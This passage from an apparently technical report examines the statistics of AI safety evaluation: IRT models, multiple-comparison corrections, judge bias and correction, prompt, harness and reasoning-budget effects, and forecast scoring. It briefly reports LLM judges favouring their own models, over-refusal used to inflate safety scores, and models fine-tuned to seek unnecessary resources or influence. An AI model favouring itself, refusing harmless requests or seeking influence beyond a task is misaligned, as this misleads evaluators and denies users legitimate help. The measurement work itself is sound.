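The largest problem is that safety may not be a single quantity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across the eight benchmarks. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both contain harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could therefore improve a model's results on the first two by making it refuse more requests of every kind. A single safety scale would hide that trade-off, even with narrower intervals.

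Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked the form of the IRT model within each benchmark. They rejected the assumption of equal discrimination across items in every case, and found little support for adding parameters for lucky guesses or careless slips. These checks support the two-parameter model over those alternatives, but do not show that a single ability is enough for each benchmark.

Item parameters are also hard to estimate from a small number of systems. Exam boards have data from thousands of students, but safety researchers often have fewer than a hundred models and thousands of items. If an item happens to separate the available models perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, and re-estimated their discrimination in the other.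 On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of the original estimate, compared with 68% when priors restrained extreme values. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 models from which to estimate two parameters for each of up to 11,435 SafetyBench items, which may be why adaptive selection did so badly there.

The number of models can also exaggerate the amount of independent evidence. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examined 1,000 entries on a public leaderboard and found only 869 distinct models, which fell into 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper argues that this redundancy does not harm item parameters with a thousand models, but inflates statistics that count models. With fewer models, redundancy may affect the item parameters too. For example, 36 of the 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came from Alibaba's Qwen family,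 and an item on which Qwen models happen to fail together could look highly discriminating.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested these concerns in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They compared four ways of fitting IRT models. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, where the faster ones still ran but gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Frontier comparisons often have both problems because they include only a few leading systems, which tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

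New systems may also fail on different items from the old ones. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination describe an item only in relation to the models tested. Suppose developers train new models to resist all the jailbreaks that separated last year's models. A short test made of those jailbreaks would then give every new model a high ability estimate, including one that had become more vulnerable to a new kind of attack. Evaluators can reduce this risk by adding some random items to every short test and checking whether the old parameters predict the results.

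Linking different tests through shared systems has a similar weakness. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how well scores on one version of a test translate to another. Costa fitted a line,

new score = α + β × old score,

after converting the scores to a suitable scale. A slope, β, of 1 means that the new test shifts all the scores by the same amount. For two versions of a benchmark from the research organisation METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, seven shared systems gave a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Doubling the old measurement therefore corresponded to about 2.3 times the new one.

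Costa also compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six shared systems. The slope was 0.98 on the log-odds scale but 1.31 in plain percentages, so the new test looked like a simple shift only on the log-odds scale. With six or seven shared systems, the analysis had 80% power to detect a slope only if it differed from 1 by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems. A safety team that links an old benchmark to its replacement through about six systems can therefore expect errors far larger than many of the gaps it wants to compare.

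### Twelve hazard categories at once

If a developer compares two equally safe systems in 12 hazard categories, and the tests are independent with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Developers can correct the p-values for this or use partial pooling.

Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. It compares the smallest of the 12 p-values with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories it flags. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/12, then flags the k categories with the smallest p-values.

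Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.003, 0.006, 0.011, 0.03 and 0.04. Without correction, all five categories would count as significant. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first three, and Holm flags only the first. Holm makes more sense when a developer wants to announce that a system is worse in a particular category. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for choosing categories to test further, because a few false alarms do little harm there.

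On short tests, both corrections may leave no significant differences. With 150 requests in 12 categories, each category has only about 12. To pass Holm's first threshold with the exact McNemar test, a category would need at least nine discordant items, all in the same direction. The example has only ten requests that B alone failed, so nine of them would have to be in one category. The analysis would almost inevitably find no significant difference in any category.

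Luettgau and colleagues say that a hierarchical model needs no correction because it estimates all the parameters together. Joint estimation gives protection only if the model also pulls the estimates towards each other, and the strength of that protection depends on the prior. With flat priors, a joint model would give the same 12 intervals as 12 separate models.

Partial pooling pulls each estimate towards zero, but it doesn't guarantee a particular rate of false alarms. If the true gap is zero in every category and the prior's standard deviation equals the standard error in each, the chance that at least one 95% credible interval excludes zero falls from 46% to about 7%. If the prior's standard deviation is three times the standard error, the chance is still 38%. Partial pooling is useful because it estimates the size of each gap, which helps more than a list of significant categories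 in deciding where to test next. A developer that has to limit false alarms can simulate data with no true differences and count how often its model produces a false alarm.

### Uncertain ranks and the best of several variants

Rankings make chance differences look more important than they are. Suppose ten equally safe systems, each with a true failure rate of 8%, answer the same 150 requests, and their results are as strongly correlated as A's and B's. The best and worst scores would be about 5 percentage points apart on average, and a leaderboard would rank the systems with those scores first and last.

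Analysts can calculate a range of possible ranks for each system from the pairwise comparisons, after correcting for the number of comparisons. If two of ten systems are significantly safer than A and three are significantly less safe, A could rank anywhere from third to seventh. With a Bayesian model, analysts can draw many sets of plausible abilities, rank the systems in each set, and report how often each system comes first. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) estimates this kind of uncertainty for an IRT model fitted with a neural network, giving credible intervals for the abilities and the probability that two models really differ.

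The bias is worse when a developer tests several variants of a system and reports only the best. Suppose B's developer tries ten system prompts on the 150 requests, and B's true failure rate is 10% with all of them. If the results with different prompts are as correlated as A's and B's, the lowest observed failure rate will average about 7%. Reporting only that rate would remove about three of the four points between B and A without making B any safer. The bias would be smaller if the variants' results were more similar.

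The International Network's advice to tune on separate items avoids this bias. If there are too few items to split, the developer can report results for all the variants and use partial pooling to estimate the best one's score. When the variants hardly differ, the pooled estimate will be close to their average of 10%.

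## Experiments that repeat the measurement: answers, judges, prompts and harnesses

If testers repeated an evaluation, the systems would answer some requests differently, and a new judge, prompt or harness would change more of the verdicts. Several researchers have repeated evaluations under varied conditions and calculated how much of the variance comes from each source.

### Repeated answers from the same models

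*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, by Sida Wang of Meta, compares more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of programming, mathematics and other subjects. Some of the data include many answers to each question (around 1,000 on MATH-500), so Wang could split the variance of the gap between two models' scores into item noise and answer noise.

On most of these tests, the paired standard error of the gap was about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score:

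SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A reader can put a rough error bar on a published gap using only the score and the number of questions, by treating the standard error of one score as the standard error of the gap. For two models with similar scores, this rule assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The correlation between A and B is 0.38, so their paired standard error of 2.5 points is slightly above the 1.9 and 2.4 points for their separate scores. If two systems' failures were unrelated, the rule would understate the standard error by a factor of 1.4.

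Wang explains the rule using the probability that a model solves each question. Across questions, these probabilities roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, so the model nearly always solves some questions, nearly always fails others, and is unpredictable on relatively few. This distribution divides the variance of one model's results, p(1 − p), equally between item noise and answer noise. If two models have the same chance of success on every question, pairing removes all the item noise. Each model still contributes answer noise of p(1 − p)/2, which adds up to p(1 − p) for the two models.

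Averaging several answers to each question can then remove most of the remaining noise. Wang illustrates this with models that solve about half of the 164 programming questions in HumanEval.

| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
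| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times the figure in the last column, so even the best design reliably detects only gaps of about 3 to 6 points or more.

These gains are larger than Zhou and colleagues found for a single model's score, where unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by at most 23%. That interval contains all the item noise. In a paired comparison of similar models, most of the item noise cancels, so averaging the answers removes a larger share of what remains. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, which may have limited the gain. On CRUXEval, a programming test, Wang found that item noise was larger than answer noise at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

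On MATH-500, the standard error from item noise was typically less than half that from answer noise, so item noise typically made up less than a fifth of the total variance. If it made up a fifth for A and B, averaging ten answers per request instead of using one would cut the standard error of the gap between their scores from 2.5 points to about 1.3. A 4-point gap would then be about three standard errors from zero.

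All of Wang's data come from tests of whether an answer is correct, and Wang leaves open whether the findings hold for other tests. Kaplan has some evidence on safety questions. Two small open models gave two answers to each of 180 questions about whether they would seek resources or influence beyond what a task needs. The 180 questions were made by rewording each of 30 basic questions six ways. In comparisons between fine-tuned versions of the same model, the models' own randomness accounted for 73 to 96% of the variance of individual replies.

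Those percentages overstate how much repetition would help, because replies to rewordings of one basic question tend to shift together. In the comparison where harmful fine-tuning had changed the model most, this correlation tripled the variance of the average. Randomness in the models' answers accounted for only about a quarter of that variance, so more answers to the same questions would have helped little. Where fine-tuning had caused no detectable change in behaviour, randomness accounted for nearly all the variance. Repeating requests is therefore most useful for comparing two nearly identical systems, such as a model before and after a minor update. For systems that differ more, adding new requests helps more than repeating old ones.

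Testers who repeat an evaluation should estimate answer noise from the results on each question. A common shortcut is to run the whole test five times and take the standard deviation of the five scores, but an estimate from only five numbers is very imprecise. Wang instead calculates the variance of the answers to each question and averages it over all the questions. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five runs, the shortcut's estimate of the variance was about 500 times as variable as Wang's.

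### How much a score depends on the judge

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, applies a similar analysis to judges. Messing calls the framework total evaluation error. It treats each verdict as a sum of effects from the item, the judge, the wording of the judge's instructions and their combinations. Once a pilot study has estimated the variance of each effect, testers can predict the precision of other designs. With N items, M judges and V wordings, the variance of the score is roughly

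item / N + judge / M + item×judge / (N × M) + wording×judge / (V × M) + smaller terms.

The second term doesn't contain N, so adding items can't reduce it.

The safety data come from AILuminate, a benchmark with 12 hazard categories from the industry group MLCommons, which funded Messing's work. Four frontier models responded to 36 demonstration prompts, and three language models judged the responses. Messing excluded three responses, leaving 141 prompt-response pairs, or items. Differences in how severe the judges were overall accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreement between judges about particular items added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%. The judges rated about 94% of the responses safe and disagreed mostly about borderline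 cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate.

Messing then projected the standard error of 360 possible designs. The usual design has one judge, one wording and all 141 items. Using three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeated verdicts from each judge would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the usual design. Testers could reduce the standard error by 9% at no extra cost by using fewer items and more judges.

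These projections apply to claims about what many possible judges would conclude on average. The percentages are rough because they come from only three judges and 141 responses to just 36 prompts. With all three judges, the three judge-related effects had a total share of 73%; removing any one judge put it between 68% and 83%. AILuminate now uses a fixed evaluator that MLCommons trained. It gives consistent scores, but any bias it has affects every score.

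Larger tests make the problem worse when you rely on the ordinary interval. Messing had three judges score 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare pairs of chatbot answers, to estimate the average verdict over all three judges and five wordings. With 100 matches, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage. With 2,000 matches, they contained the overall average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's average.

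### Strict judges and biased judges

A strict judge raises every system's failure rate. If it adds 3 points to both A's and B's rates, the gap between them is still 4 points. Most of the 43.8% would therefore cancel in a comparison, but it matters a great deal for a claim that a system fails on fewer than 5% of requests. If a judge favours one of the two systems, the error does not cancel, and Messing acknowledges that the framework has no term for it.

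Kaplan reports that the judge matters much less, because the study uses the same classifier throughout and compares versions of one model. When the classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it contributed only 2 to 16% of the variance of individual replies in a comparison. This is compatible with Messing's result, which measured how much a score would change with another judge rather than how much random error one fixed judge adds to a difference.

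Kaplan also argues that a fixed judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change to the model. As a check, Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same model and found no difference beyond chance. Because both sets came from the same model, this check can't detect whether a judge favours one developer's model over another's.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models judge one another's answers, which makes it possible to measure such favouritism. It used MT-Bench, a set of 80 general conversations scored from 1 to 10, and MindEval, which simulates 50 mental-health support sessions and scores empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher each judge scored GPT-5.2 than Claude Sonnet 4.6, calculated from the paper's published averages.

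| Judge | MT-Bench, GPT minus Claude | MindEval, GPT minus Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.05 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.09 | −0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.76 | −0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.03 | −1.45 |

The judges differed in more than overall severity, which alone would have left the numbers in each column about the same. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 rated itself well above Claude, while the other four judges saw little difference or preferred Claude. On MindEval, Claude gave itself by far the largest advantage, but GPT-5.2 also rated Claude higher than itself. Self-preference doesn't explain everything, since Gemini, which wasn't one of the two models being compared, also favoured Claude strongly on MindEval.

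Zhu and colleagues propose giving each item to one judge and rotating through the panel, so that every judge scores the same number of items. This costs no more than using a single judge. For a budget of B judge calls per item, the variance that remains after setting item noise aside is

- (K × answer noise + residual) / nB if all K judges score every answer,
- (answer noise + judge variance + residual) / nB if each answer gets one random judge,
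- (answer noise + residual) / nB with rotation.

Rotation has the lowest variance because it cancels the judges' average offsets and allows more answers than scoring each answer K times. On MT-Bench with five calls per item, it reduced variance by 27 to 40% compared with random assignment.

The methods also differed in how often they put a different model first from the one that led on the full five-judge average. A single judge did so in 51% of repetitions, random assignment in 33%, all five judges in 27% and rotation in 20%. A judge that was equally strict with all five models couldn't change their order, so the 51% comes from favouritism and the remaining noise. The rates are high partly because the top two models were only 0.03 points apart on the full average. On MindEval, where the leader was well ahead, a single judge put a different model first in 20% of repetitions and the other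 methods never did.

A biased judge can also skew the panel's average. GPT-5.2 led Claude by about 0.1 points on MT-Bench, but without the scores GPT-5.2 gave as a judge, Claude would have led by 0.06, which is practically a tie. Testers who compare A and B should leave both developers' models off the panel and have the same judge score both systems' answers to each request, so that the comparison stays paired. Judges from other developers may still share a bias, which rotating them can't remove.

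### Correcting failure rates for judge errors

If testers know how often the judge is wrong, they can correct the failure rates. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. Flagged responses consist of real failures that the judge caught and acceptable responses that it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

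Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language-model judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Correcting for its errors changes A's failure rate from 6% to (0.06 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 4.5%, and B's from 10% to (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 9.1%. B's corrected rate is twice A's, a larger ratio than the observed one, because each system has about three false alarms, which make up a third of A's nine flagged responses but only a fifth of B's 15.

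The correction divides both the gap and its standard error by 0.88. The gap grows from 4 to 4.5 points and the standard error from 2.5 to 2.8, so the gap is no more significant than before. With a poor judge, the divisor can be much smaller. A sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 60% give a divisor of 0.3, which would more than triple both numbers.

A judge can also miss many failures even when it produces no false positives. Kaplan tested a classifier of medical advice on answers to 200 questions from a published dataset and found that it passed every correct answer but flagged only 77% of the harmful ones. The classifier labelled 54% of one fine-tuned model's answers harmful. If its error rates were the same on those answers, the true rate was about 70%.

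### Adding the uncertainty about the judge

Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled, and the interval should include the uncertainty of those estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. For failure rates it is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²,

where p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. People have labelled m₀ acceptable responses and m₁ failures.

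If the judge's accuracy were known exactly, the standard error of A's corrected rate would be 2.2 points. With labels for 100 acceptable responses and 100 failures, it would be 2.7 points, and almost all of the increase comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity. When failures are rare, most responses are acceptable, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects many of them. Labelling 180 acceptable responses and 20 failures instead would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues describe a procedure that labels a small pilot sample and then chooses the best split.

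If a judge wrongly flags two of 100 acceptable responses, its true false-alarm rate could still be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%. At 6%, all nine of A's observed failures could be false alarms.

If the judge is equally accurate on A and B, the gap between them is much less sensitive to this, because the false-alarm rate cancels from the numerator, leaving 0.04 / (s + c − 1). If the specificity were 93% instead of 98%, the corrected gap would be 4.8 points instead of 4.5.

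### When the judge is more accurate on one system

Lee and colleagues show that the correction can be reused on other data if the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is right or wrong. But the verdict may also depend on how the system writes. For instance, a judge might mistakenly flag refusals that explain the dangerous topic at length. In the running example, a 2% false-alarm rate on A's responses and 6.2% on B's would produce the entire observed gap even if both systems actually failed on 4.5% of requests.

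Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how a judge's accuracy differs between the models it marks. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, which have known correct answers. Fiedler summarizes a judge's quality as J, the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's, while the judge Mistral Large had 0.09 and 0.38. For each judge, the difference between the two models' answers was statistically significant.

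On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put the better model 4.6 points behind, a larger gap than the one between A and B. The judge's J didn't differ significantly between the two models (0.40 and 0.52), so a check that the judge is equally accurate on both could easily miss a bias of this size. Fiedler also reports a case where correcting both models with the same sensitivity and specificity gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations with a poor judge (J = 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other), this shared correction was worse than no correction.

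Fiedler used knowledge questions, and judges may behave differently when they assess refusals and harmful help, so a safety team would have to measure its own judge. Detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 2% and 6.2% with 80% power would take about 350 labelled acceptable responses from each system, more than the 150 requests can provide.

On a test this short, a simpler solution is for people to grade the 24 responses that the judge flagged, without knowing which system wrote them. All the judge's false alarms are among those 24, so this removes them for both systems, whatever the judge's bias. At a sensitivity of 90%, the judge would miss only about two real failures among the other 276 responses, and it isn't needed at all if people have time to grade all 300.

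### Combining a few human labels with many judge verdicts

On a test with 10,000 requests, people can grade only a sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the sample to measure the judge's average error and subtracts it. For a comparison of two systems, the steps are:

1. Calculate the gap between the systems on all items from the judge's verdicts.
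2. Have people label both systems' responses to a random sample of items.
3. On that sample, subtract the gap in the judge's verdicts from the gap in the human labels.
4. Add the result to the gap from step 1.

This method allows the judge's accuracy to differ between the two systems, because the sample contains responses from each. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts a weight that minimizes the variance, so a poor judge has little influence. In Fiedler's simulations, its intervals had close to 95% coverage even when the judge was much more accurate on one model.

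The two parts of the variance add up. If the labelled items are separate from the test items, the variance is

variance of the judged differences / number of judged items + variance of the judge's errors in the difference / number of labelled items.

Suppose A and B answer another 100 requests and people label all 200 responses. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity is wrong on only 2 to 3% of responses, but correcting for its errors raises the standard error of the gap from 2.5 to 3.3 points. The standard error rises because the correction doesn't assume that the judge has the same error rates for both systems. For a test of 150 requests, it would be better to have people label responses from the test itself. With thousands of judged requests, the error from sampling those requests becomes very small, and the human-labeled sample largely determines the precision.

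*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to test whether one system's failure rate is below a fixed limit. The null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, so the test limits the chance of certifying an unsafe system. The method first converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate at which the judge flags responses. With the same judge, a true limit of 10% becomes 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 10.8%. For a 5% error rate, the method then lowers this limit by 1.645 standard errors, which include the uncertainty about the judge.

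Suppose the judge has scored 10,000 responses and people have labelled another 500, including 50 failures. The system passes if the judge flags fewer than 9.5% of the 10,000, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 8.5%. The small human sample causes 85% of the variance, and if the judge's accuracy were known exactly, the cut-off for flagged responses would be 10.3%. If testers used only the 500 human labels, the observed failure rate would have to be below 7.8% for the system to pass, so the judge helps here. Feng and colleagues prove that a judge helps only if it is accurate enough, and a test that uses a poor judge can be less powerful than one that uses only the human labels.

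In their experiments, which included data on hate speech and on the safety of chatbot responses, prediction-powered inference was often more powerful than their own method. They accept the lower power because their method shows how the judge fails, which helps in choosing a better judge. The formula can understate uncertainty when failures are rare. If the human-labelled sample contains five failures and the judge catches all of them, the formula estimates a sensitivity of 100% with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues avoid this in their interval by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary error to the counts behind each estimate.

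### Prompt wording and infrastructure

Prompts and harnesses affect comparisons in the same way as judges. Changing them alters the gap between two systems only when it affects one system's failure rate more than the other's. In OpenAI's test of office agents, for example, a written policy on when to ask the user reduced the gap between its two models from 15 points to 5.

Minor changes in wording often have little effect. When Messing gave three models the MMLU questions with four different prompts, average accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the models wrote long responses that the software cut off. Messing excluded that prompt because all the prompts were supposed to ask for the same answer format. Counting the unfinished responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from under 3% to 70%.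 This increase would have come from how the test handled long answers, so testers should read some responses before they attribute a change in score to the model.

Agents may be more sensitive to changes in wording. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five runs per task. The agents often handled technical faults well, such as timeouts and malformed responses from other software. But they could fail or take different actions when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The comment gives no figures for these effects and describes its findings as preliminary.

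Repeated runs also helped the Princeton researchers distinguish agents with the same average score. If an agent fails on the same few tasks every time, its developer can look for the cause, but failures on different tasks in each run are harder to prevent.

Evidence is mixed on whether servers affect scores. Messing cites measurements by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which technical differences between runs made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points, even at temperature zero. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's results varied by up to about three points between rented servers. However, two sets of answers from one model typically differed by about that much by chance, and the evidence for a server effect disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. Running both systems on the same server in the same session is still an easy precaution.

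### Reasoning budgets

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers or users can limit the length of that reasoning in tokens (pieces of words). Kaplan varied this limit for two versions of the open model Qwen3.5-9B. One was fine-tuned on correct medical advice, and the other on a mixture in which 75% of the advice was harmful. The table shows results on the questions about seeking unnecessary resources or influence.

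| Limit on reasoning | Failure rate, correct advice | Extra failures, 75% harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 15.6% | 20.9 points |
| 256 tokens | 6.1% | 4.7 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 5.3% | 1.7 points |
| 4,096 tokens | 3.3% | 4.4 points |

The same two models are 21 points apart without reasoning and 2 to 5 points apart with it. The differences among the three gaps with reasoning could be due to chance, but the drop from 21 points could not. In a test with reasoning on, the second model would look nearly as safe as the first, but a user who turned reasoning off to save time would get far more harmful behaviour from it. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. The result comes from one small model with deliberately harmful training, so the effect may be much smaller between two ordinary frontier systems.

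Testers also need a rule for when a model runs out of tokens before answering. In another of Kaplan's experiments, this happened at least once on 30% of questions for the version trained on correct advice and on 40% for a version trained only on harmful advice. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, responses that followed unfinished reasoning looked somewhat less safe, though the intervals overlapped. Discarding unfinished attempts could therefore hide some failures, and hide more of them for the system that runs out of tokens more often.

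### Harnesses that suit one model better

*Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the ReAct harness changed safety scores by less than 2 points overall. This overall effect cancels when both systems use the same harness, but the harness can still affect the comparison if it suits one model better than the other. Messing estimated this second effect from 22,198 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer tasks, with 17 models and six harnesses.

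After allowing for each model's average performance and each harness's average effect, the scores of model-harness combinations still varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The gap between two models in the same harness therefore has a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. Two models that are equally good on average across harnesses could easily be 4 points apart in any one of them, even if the test had unlimited tasks. The benchmark's published intervals, which count only the variation between repeated runs, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When variation between tasks and harnesses was included, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

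Terminal-Bench measures capability, so the figure for a safety test could be higher or lower. A company that will use A or B only in the tested harness can ignore the error from the choice of harness. If developers will build their own harnesses around the models, testers need results from several. Averaging over six harnesses would reduce the 5 points to about 2.

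## Forecasting contests: testing small differences in skill on few questions

Some evaluations ask a system for a probability instead of a response that passes or fails. For example, they may ask how likely it is that a bird flu outbreak will reach a certain size by January, or that the answer the system just gave is correct. Evaluators then need a fair way to score probabilities and a test of whether the difference between two average scores is due to more than chance. Economists and meteorologists have worked on such tests for decades because their forecasting records are often short.

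### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome. The same forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't.

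Both scores are strictly proper, so forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. If you believe an event is 70% likely and say so, your expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If you say 100%, it rises to 0.30, which is worse. If the score were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, you would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve your expected score.

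This property is easy to lose by accident. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs a contest for AI forecasters called ForecastBench, now reports results on a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √Brier score). FRI first claimed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index was strictly proper, then withdrew the claim in March 2026 after a reader objected. For a single question, the index depends only on the plain gap between the forecast and the outcome. The rankings did not change, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

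A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference's score).

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Against that reference, a score of 0.081 is a skill of 68%, and a score of 0.101 is a skill of 60%. For rare events, skill depends heavily on the choice of reference. If 2% of the listed dangers come true, a forecaster who says 2% every time scores 0.0196, which is a skill of 92% against constant 50% forecasts and zero against the base rate.

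The log score separates forecasts of rare events more sharply than the Brier score does. Suppose one system gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. *Towards Improving the Framework for Probabilistic Forecast Evaluation*, a conference abstract on climate forecasts, treats this sensitivity to bad misses as an advantage of the log score. On a short test, it also means one question can decide the result. A forecast of 0% for something that happens scores infinity.

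### Forecasts of risk and stated confidence

ForecastBench includes some questions about serious risks. One asked whether the US would report 10,000 or more human cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026, and another asked about military casualties in hostilities between India and Pakistan. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, criticizes contests for also including questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings. A high average score is therefore only weak evidence that a system can forecast the risks a government cares about.

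The same scores apply to a system's confidence in its own work, such as an agent's estimate of the chance that a command will delete files. Suppose two systems both answer 80% of questions correctly, but one assigns 80% confidence to every answer and the other assigns 95%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.160 and 0.183. An accuracy test would show no difference, although a user who relies on the second system's confidence will check too few of its answers. Detecting the gap in Brier scores with 80% power takes about 220 questions.

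In general, the number of questions depends on how much the difference between two forecasters' scores varies from question to question. If the average Brier gap is 0.01 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the usual formula gives

n = 7.85 × 0.1² / 0.01² = 785 independent questions

for 80% power. With 30 questions, only a gap of about 0.05 or more would be reliably detectable.

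### Why naive tests miss real differences

Weather scientists often compared two forecasting models by calculating each one's mean squared error over the same years, then applying a test that treats the two errors as independent. They aren't independent, because when one model forecasts an unusual season badly, the other usually does too. *Comparing Forecast Skill*, a 2014 paper by the climate scientists Timothy DelSole and Michael Tippett, shows that such tests are biased towards finding no difference, and that the bias is substantial for typical seasonal forecasts.

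Suppose the two forecasters' Brier scores each have a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, and the correlation between them is 0.78. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the calculation above. A test that ignores the correlation would use 0.21. With 785 questions, its power to detect the gap of 0.01 would be about 9% instead of 80%, and reaching 80% would take about 2,500 questions.

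In *Recent Developments in Forecast Quality Assessment*, DelSole (2018) shows a figure from an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report as an example of the practice, and warns that the usual tests may have missed real improvements in climate models.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, gave economists a test that avoids this problem by working with the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each question. It allows almost any scoring rule, and the errors needn't follow a normal distribution. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, √(V/n), where

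V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart, and h is how many periods ahead the forecasters predict. The covariances matter because forecasts made close together often succeed or fail together. If two systems forecast prices every week for four weeks ahead, consecutive forecasts cover three of the same weeks. With correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 between differences one, two and three weeks apart, V is 3.4 times γ₀, so the number of questions needed rises from 785 to about 2,670.

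Ignoring the correlation between two forecasters' scores makes a test too likely to miss a real difference in skill. Ignoring correlation over time usually has the opposite effect, making the test too likely to find a difference that doesn't exist. A tester who ignores both can't assume that the errors cancel.

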